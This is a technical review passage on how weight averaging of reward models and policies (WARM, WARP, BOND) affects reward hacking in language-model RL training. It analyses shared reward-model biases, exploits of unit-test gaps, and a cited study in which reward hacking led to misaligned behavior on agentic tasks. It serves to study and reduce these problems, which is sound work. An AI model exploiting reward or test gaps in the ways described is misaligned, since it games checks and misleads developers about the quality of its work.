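Merging WARP's runs could still weaken exploits that only one run found. SLERP multiplies each of two perpendicular task vectors by 0.71. If small weight changes have roughly additive effects, an exploit that only one run learned keeps 71% of its strength, while one that both learned equally rises to 141%. A linear merge would leave them at 50% and 100%. The same factors apply to real improvements, so merging favors whatever the runs share, good or bad. LITI then moves the merged weights back toward the initialization, which weakens both exploits. With η = 0.3, the shared exploit falls to about 42% of its original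 strength and the unshared one to 21%, but the next iteration trains on the same reward model and can strengthen them again.

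## Which reward errors does averaging leave in place?

Averaging weakens the errors that differ between training runs and keeps the errors that every run makes. For example, Ramé and colleagues write that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM will probably do so too.

In the simplified two-layer network, averaging also leaves in place an error that every run learns. If every run learns to reward length, the probability p of learning it is 1, so the weight on length is p = 1 in a large ensemble and p² = 1 in a large weight average.

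Averaging weights can make length more important relative to everything else. Suppose the reward also depends on four features of good content, each with the same weight as length, and that a run learns each feature with probability 0.5. The table shows the expected weights.

| Reward model | Weight on length | Total weight on content | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction ensemble | 1 | 2.00 | 33% |
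| Weight average of 6 runs | 1 | 1.17 | 46% |
| Weight average of infinitely many runs | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

With a fixed KL penalty, the policy has as much incentive to write long summaries as it did before averaging, but only about half as much to improve their content. A developer might lower the penalty to make up for the smaller rewards, but that would increase the incentive for length. If every run learns the content features and only some learn to reward length, averaging preserves the incentive to improve content and weakens the incentive for length.

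### Errors that current reward models share

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models for several kinds of bias. Four were close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

One test of length bias used school mathematics questions with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. All five models tested were biased. The DeBERTa model favored long answers, while several of the newer models penalized them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models were trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, and the curation seems to have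 overcorrected. Averaging models from several training runs on such data would preserve the bias against long answers.

Other biases had the same direction in all five models. Each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was stated with doubt. The models also tended to agree with the user, siding with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that reward models can favor.

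Although the five models came from different developers and several pre-trained networks, a prediction ensemble of all five would still prefer confident wrong answers. It would, however, dilute the worst model's bias. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ensembles whose members differed in pre-training.

### Would different training data help?

Ramé and colleagues suggested training the reward models on data from different groups of labelers, but did not test this. In the two-layer network, the benefit depends on how much the groups disagree. If only half of the groups reward length, the weight on length falls to 0.5 in a large ensemble and 0.25 in a large weight average. If half favor long summaries and half favor short ones equally strongly, the preferences cancel out under either method. If all the groups favor long summaries, training on separate data does not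 reduce that preference.

New labels may also do little about biases that come from pre-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models, to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. Neither preference is clearly an error, but the difference came from the underlying language models.

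The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then leveled off. Switching to a different preference dataset made little difference, but adding data largely closed the gap at roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

WARM's reward models all start from the same pre-trained network, so they share whatever biases it has. A developer who wants to vary those biases by using different pre-trained networks has to run a prediction ensemble.

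Models trained from the same pre-trained network can differ quite a lot and still average well. Rewarded soups, for example, successfully averaged policies trained on different rewards. But in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, models trained with different loss functions were no longer linearly connected. This suggests that changing the labels is safer than changing the loss, but neither study tested reward models from different groups of labelers. A developer would need to check the averaged model on each group's labels, because it could work well overall and still predict a minority's preferences poorly.

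### Correcting an error that every run shares

Ramé and colleagues name two other possible remedies, invariance penalties and last-layer retraining, again without testing them.

An invariance penalty can remove a preference for length only if the data include at least one group in which longer summaries are not better. If labelers favor long summaries in every group, length looks as reliable as a real sign of quality, so the penalty does not remove the preference.

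Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and fits a new final layer on a small, balanced dataset, such as one where good summaries are short as often as they are long. This suits WARM because the developer has to correct only one network, while in an ensemble each member would need its own correction.

Fein and colleagues tested a close relative of this idea. They took the last-layer features h of long and short correct answers, and used the difference between the two averages to find a direction v (of length 1) that represents length. They then removed that direction from the features of every answer:

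h′ = h − (v · h)v.

If the final layer is linear with weights ω, the new reward is

ω · h′ = [ω − (v · ω)v] · h.

Removing the direction from the features therefore has the same effect as editing the final layer, with no retraining.

When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to general instructions, the correlation between reward and answer length within a prompt weakened on average from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy on a reward-model benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the bias against expressing doubt, but the researchers couldn't use it to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as reducing agreement with right ones. An edit to the last layer works only if the network represents the bias separately from the useful information.

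Removing one shared error can also lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with RL against one of the same reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest one.

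| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

With the length penalty, confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. RL without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy could no longer earn reward through length, so it learned to use confident wording instead. However, the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and some of that loss may have occurred because shorter responses left less room for reasoning.

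Removing length as a feature from a weight-averaged reward model would leave every other feature that all the runs had learned with its full weight. Duan and colleagues say that corrections for a single bias usually generalize poorly beyond narrow settings.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed dataset can miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and a harmful overcorrection can get identical scores on such a dataset, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write. In one of their tests, an existing method for removing length bias cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models ended up penalizing length.

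Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, using RL or best-of-N, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 papers they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

### When the reward is a program

In coding and mathematics, the reward often comes from a program, such as unit tests that check the policy's code. A program has no learned weights to average, so WARM doesn't apply. If the developer adds a learned reward to the test results, WARM can improve the learned part. WARP can average the policies in either case, because it needs only their weights.

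Any gap in the tests is open to every run, so merging helps only if some runs fail to find it. Suppose the SFT model exploits the gap in a fraction f of its programs. A run that samples n programs comes across the exploit at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table uses n = 1.15 million, the number of answers in one of WARP's 9,000-step runs. It assumes that f doesn't change before the run finds the exploit and that the runs are independent.

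| How often the SFT model uses the exploit | Chance that one run finds it | Chance that both of two runs find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 programs | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 68% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 11% | 1% |

A policy that finds an exploit once may not learn it, so learning an exploit is less likely than finding it. Still, different runs are likely to share the common exploits, and longer training adds rarer ones to those they share. Even when policies differ, averaging may only produce a compromise between them, as Zheng, Chambon and colleagues saw when they interpolated between policies trained on loose and strict tests.

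A more direct solution is to require each program to pass all of a developer's test suites. This resembles the worst-case rule for reward models, but there are no scales to match because each test returns only a pass or a fail. It can't catch an error that every suite misses.

Reward hacking on such tasks can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, examined reward hacking in Anthropic's production RL. It found that safety training could work on prompts like the training prompts while misaligned behavior persisted on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering. If every run has learned such behavior, merging the policies will probably preserve it, and testing the merged policy only in ordinary conversation could miss it.

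### When the reward is a language-model judge

Some developers use a language model as a judge and turn its written verdict into a reward. If they fine-tune several judges from the same base model, they can average the judges' weights. A developer who only prompts an existing model has one set of weights, so there is nothing to average, even with several prompts.

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one judge to grade single answers from 1 to 5 and another to pick the better of two answers, then merged their weights. The merged judge could do both tasks, and it outperformed judges trained on either task alone or on both together. They tried six merging methods, including a plain average and SLERP. The best was DARE-Linear, which drops a random part of each task vector, scales up the rest and averages the results.

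On one benchmark, the merged 7-billion-parameter judge's grades correlated with human grades at 0.545, compared with 0.449 for an earlier 13-billion-parameter judge and 0.679 for GPT-4. Merging accounts for only part of the improvement over the earlier judge, because the base model and training data also changed.

This trial shows that judges can learn different tasks and still average well, but it gives little evidence about reward hacking. Kim and colleagues evaluated the judges on fixed answers and did not train a policy against them. The two judges also shared a source of error, because the researchers built the second judge's pairs from the first judge's training answers and used the existing grades to decide which answer was better. If those grades favored long answers, both judges could learn the same preference, and averaging would keep it.

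*EvoLM* (2026) compared several ways of combining the rewards from five small judges, drawn from four model families, instead of combining the judges' weights. The policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%, while those trained with combinations scored between 66.2% and 67.7%. Simply averaging the judges' scores ranked answers especially badly, probably because the judges used their scales differently. A weight-averaged judge would avoid this problem, but the developers could not have averaged these judges' weights because the judges came from different pre-trained models.

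## Who has used these methods, and what do they cost?

Google DeepMind and Meta have both used weight averaging to train language models they released. Each describes it in only a sentence or two and gives no figures for what it contributed.

### Averaging in released models

Google's open Gemma models come closest to using WARM and WARP as published. In *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team (2024) writes, "We average different models obtained by running our pipeline with different hyperparameters." In that sentence, the team cites WARP but doesn't mention SLERP or an EMA anchor. The team also describes averaging "the models obtained after each phase". This could mean averaging the SFT model with the RL policy, which would work like LITI, or averaging several runs within each phase. The team tested other design choices separately, including network depth and the type of attention, but not averaging.

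*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), by the same team, describes an RL phase based on "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and a third method called BOND, but doesn't explain the improvements. Some of the rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and others came from running the policy's code and checking its answers to mathematics problems.

On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the largest Gemma 3 model had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for the largest Gemma 2. That gap implies people would prefer Gemma 3's answer about 66% of the time. These judges are independent of the reward model, but Google had also changed the pre-training data, the architecture and the rewards, so the gap can't be credited to weight averaging alone. The Gemma 3 report's ablations, which change one design choice at a time,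 cover attention, long inputs, the size of the teacher model and vision.

Three researchers who worked on both WARM and WARP (Ramé, Ferret and Vieillard) were core contributors to Gemma 2, so Google's use of averaging in that model is not an independent endorsement. Its use shows that the developers found averaging practical in a full training pipeline, but it doesn't show how much reward hacking averaging prevented.

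Meta's use of weight averaging is more independent of WARM. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged models at each stage of post-training: reward modeling, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The averaged models came from experiments with different data or settings, which allows more variety than WARM's runs on a single dataset. Meta cites earlier work on weight averaging, including model soups, but not WARM, and its description of the method doesn't compare averaged models with unaveraged ones.

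Llama 3's reward model also faced less optimization pressure than WARM did in RL. Meta used it mainly to choose training examples, typically keeping the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. By the best-of-N formula, this selection shifts the policy by at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats of KL divergence per round, while some WARM policies drifted by more than 1,000 nats. The drift can add up over Llama 3's six rounds, but Meta collected new preference labels in each one.

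Other developers merge policies mainly to combine abilities. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes models for Southeast Asian languages. For the one based on Gemma 2, the developers merged their fine-tuned model with Google's, trained the result on preference pairs, and then merged the trained policy with three other models. One of the three was the model that preference training had started from, so the final merge moved the policy part of the way back toward that model, much as LITI does.

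Some developers have no reward model to average. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which programs check every answer. The developers chose this partly to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. They ran RL twice, for two versions of the model, and never merged the results.

### How BOND works

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) trains a policy to produce in a single attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N sampling would pick. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from the distribution of best-of-N answers. Let p(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. If exact ties are rare, best-of-N produces y with probability

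π_BoN(y) ≈ π_start(y) · N · p(y)^(N−1).

With N = 8, the best possible answer becomes eight times as likely, and a median answer becomes one sixteenth as likely. The resulting distribution is also the exact solution of RL with a KL penalty if the reward is log p(y) and the penalty strength c is 1/(N − 1).

BOND's target depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. If WARM shrinks all the rewards by a third, the target stays the same, so the smaller scale of weight-averaged rewards no longer changes the effective KL penalty. An answer that the reward model overrates by 100 points gains no more than one it overrates by just enough to rank first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes BOND more robust to reward hacking. They also note that the logarithm pushes the policy away from bad answers more strongly than it pushes it toward the very best ones.

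Estimating a best-of-N distribution directly takes a lot of compute when N is large, so BOND uses a moving anchor. It trains the policy to match the best of two answers from the anchor, updates the anchor toward the policy, and repeats. Taking the best of two answers that are each already the best of two is the same as taking the best of four, so ten exact rounds would reach best-of-1,024. Each later round adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL. In the experiments, KL grew roughly linearly during training.

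The repeated rounds also weaken the protection that ranking gives, because ranking only slows the spread of a trick. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers contain a trick that makes the reward model rank them above all others. After one exact round, the policy uses the trick in 0.2% of its answers, after ten rounds in 64%, and after thirteen in more than 99.9%.

The practical version, J-BOND, updates the anchor continuously. At each training step, for each prompt:

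1. The policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two.
2. The policy learns to imitate the higher-scoring of the anchor's two answers.
3. The policy's own answer receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise.
4. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the anchor.
5. The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's (2% in the main experiments).

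The value −log 16 makes the expected reward for a median answer match the ideal reward. A median answer loses to both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −¼ · log 16 = log 0.5.

The anchor in step 5 is the same kind of moving average as WARP's, but it supplies the answers to beat as well as the reference for the penalty. With Gemma 7B, a continuously updated anchor gave the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, at a noticeably lower KL. J-BOND also had a better KL-reward front than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. As with WARP, these fronts plot the reward the policy was optimizing, so they can't show whether BOND reduces reward hacking.

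Google trained Gemma 1.1 with J-BOND. The WARP paper compares its model with Gemma 1.1 on the six standard benchmarks, and because the two models were trained with different RL algorithms, it is even harder to attribute WARP's gain to merging. Google trained Gemma 2 with an RL algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's but a different reward model.

### The cost of averaging reward models

Let T be the cost of training one reward model and S the cost of scoring the policy's answers with it during RL. The totals are:

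- Single reward model: T + S
- WARM: M·T + S
- Prediction ensemble: M·T + M·S

How much computation WARM saves over an ensemble depends on how many answers the developer scores. The reward models in the WARM experiments trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128. If each batch held 128 pairs, one model processed 2.56 million answers. Training on an answer takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, so T equals the computation needed to score about 7.7 million answers. The table combines this with the number of answers in WARP's runs, which also used batches of 128. All figures are in millions of scored answers and assume equally long answers.

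| Reward model | Training | Scoring one 9,000-step run | Scoring all of WARP's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.7 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| WARM, M = 6 | 46.1 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Ensemble, M = 6 | 46.1 | 6.9 | 50.7 |

For a single RL run, training the reward models takes most of the computation, so WARM uses only 11% less than the ensemble in total. Over all of WARP's runs, WARM uses 44% less. A developer who already trains several reward models to find the best settings needs little extra computation for training with either WARM or the ensemble.

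Weight averaging would save more evaluations with J-BOND, because J-BOND scores three answers per prompt. A weight average of six reward models would need three evaluations per prompt, compared with 18 for an ensemble of the six.

Memory use also depends on the size of the reward model. *Gemma 2* used one about ten times as large as the policy. For a 9-billion-parameter policy, such a reward model would have about 90 billion parameters and need about 180 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. An ensemble of six would need more than 1,000 gigabytes throughout RL.

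The ensemble would also slow each training step. If running the policy over an answer takes one unit, then writing the answer, training on it and comparing it with the anchor take about five units in total. One large reward model adds 10 and six add 60, so the ensemble raises the total from 15 to 65. Ono and colleagues found that an ensemble of small models added no time, but that wouldn't hold for the large models here.

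These totals leave out the cost of selecting reward models for WARM. To choose the best six, Ramé and colleagues had to train four more and label the OOD pairs used for ranking. The ranking set was almost four fifths the size of the training set, so having people label it would be expensive. A much smaller set would probably be enough, but it would be harder to separate models whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

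### The cost of averaging policies

WARP needs several RL runs in every iteration, and Ramé and colleagues describe its training as compute-intensive. They trained two policies in each of five iterations, for 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two.

| Iterations completed | Total policy steps | Multiple of one 9,000-step run | Elapsed steps with parallel runs |
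|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 2.0 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 3.6 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 46,000 | 5.1 | 23,000 |
| 4 | 56,000 | 6.2 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 66,000 | 7.3 | 33,000 |

A developer with enough machines can do both runs in an iteration at the same time, because the runs don't need to share data until the merge. The merged policy takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

WARP's first iteration gave the largest gain per additional training step. It produced just over half of WARP's gain in the side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B and took 9,000 more steps than training a single policy. The second and third iterations produced the rest of the gain and took another 28,000 steps. The last two took 20,000 steps and did not improve judged quality, so stopping after the third would have reduced training by 30%.

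Merging five policies once would take 45,000 steps, almost the same as three iterations with two policies each. The five runs could happen in parallel and finish in the time of one, but the three iterations have to run in sequence. Merging five policies gave the best KL-reward front for a single iteration, but the side-by-side scores cover only the two-policy version, so it isn't clear which approach produces better answers.

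Another alternative is a longer single run. The fair comparison for the first iteration would be one policy trained for 18,000 steps and then moved part of the way back toward its initialization with LITI, but single runs in the main experiments stop at 9,000 steps.

### What else could the same budget buy?

A developer could spend the extra computation on one larger reward model. On the same data, training a model six times as large takes roughly as much computation as training six small ones. Running the larger model also takes about as much computation as running an ensemble of the six.

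In the WARM experiments, the control reward model, which was one size larger than the proxies, was about four points more accurate on the OOD pairs, several times the gain from averaging. The comparison is rough because the control model also came from a different pre-training run. No policy was trained with it, so its effect on a policy is unknown. The two approaches can also be combined by averaging several large reward models.

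The other main alternative is to collect new preference data, and its value depends on which answers the labelers compare. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, increasing a dataset from 100,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 7.5%, even if the KL budget grows to match. Labeling the policy's latest answers could help much more. Gao and colleagues calculate that six rounds of relabeling add β·d·log 6, or about 1.8·β·d, to the final gold reward. In their formula for RL, this lowers the loss from out-of-range answers, per unit of distance d, to that of a policy one sixth as far from its start.

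These estimates can't be turned into a price comparison, because they count labeled comparisons, while WARM's cost is in computation. Meta reports the mix of its preference data in percentages but gives no price. Llama 3's training used both averaged reward models and new labels in every round, which suggests that a large developer need not choose between them.

Fresh labels and data cleaning can also correct errors that averaging would keep. In early rounds, Meta noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks in its mostly model-generated training data. It used simple rules to remove or change these examples, and limited the share of examples with overused apologies.
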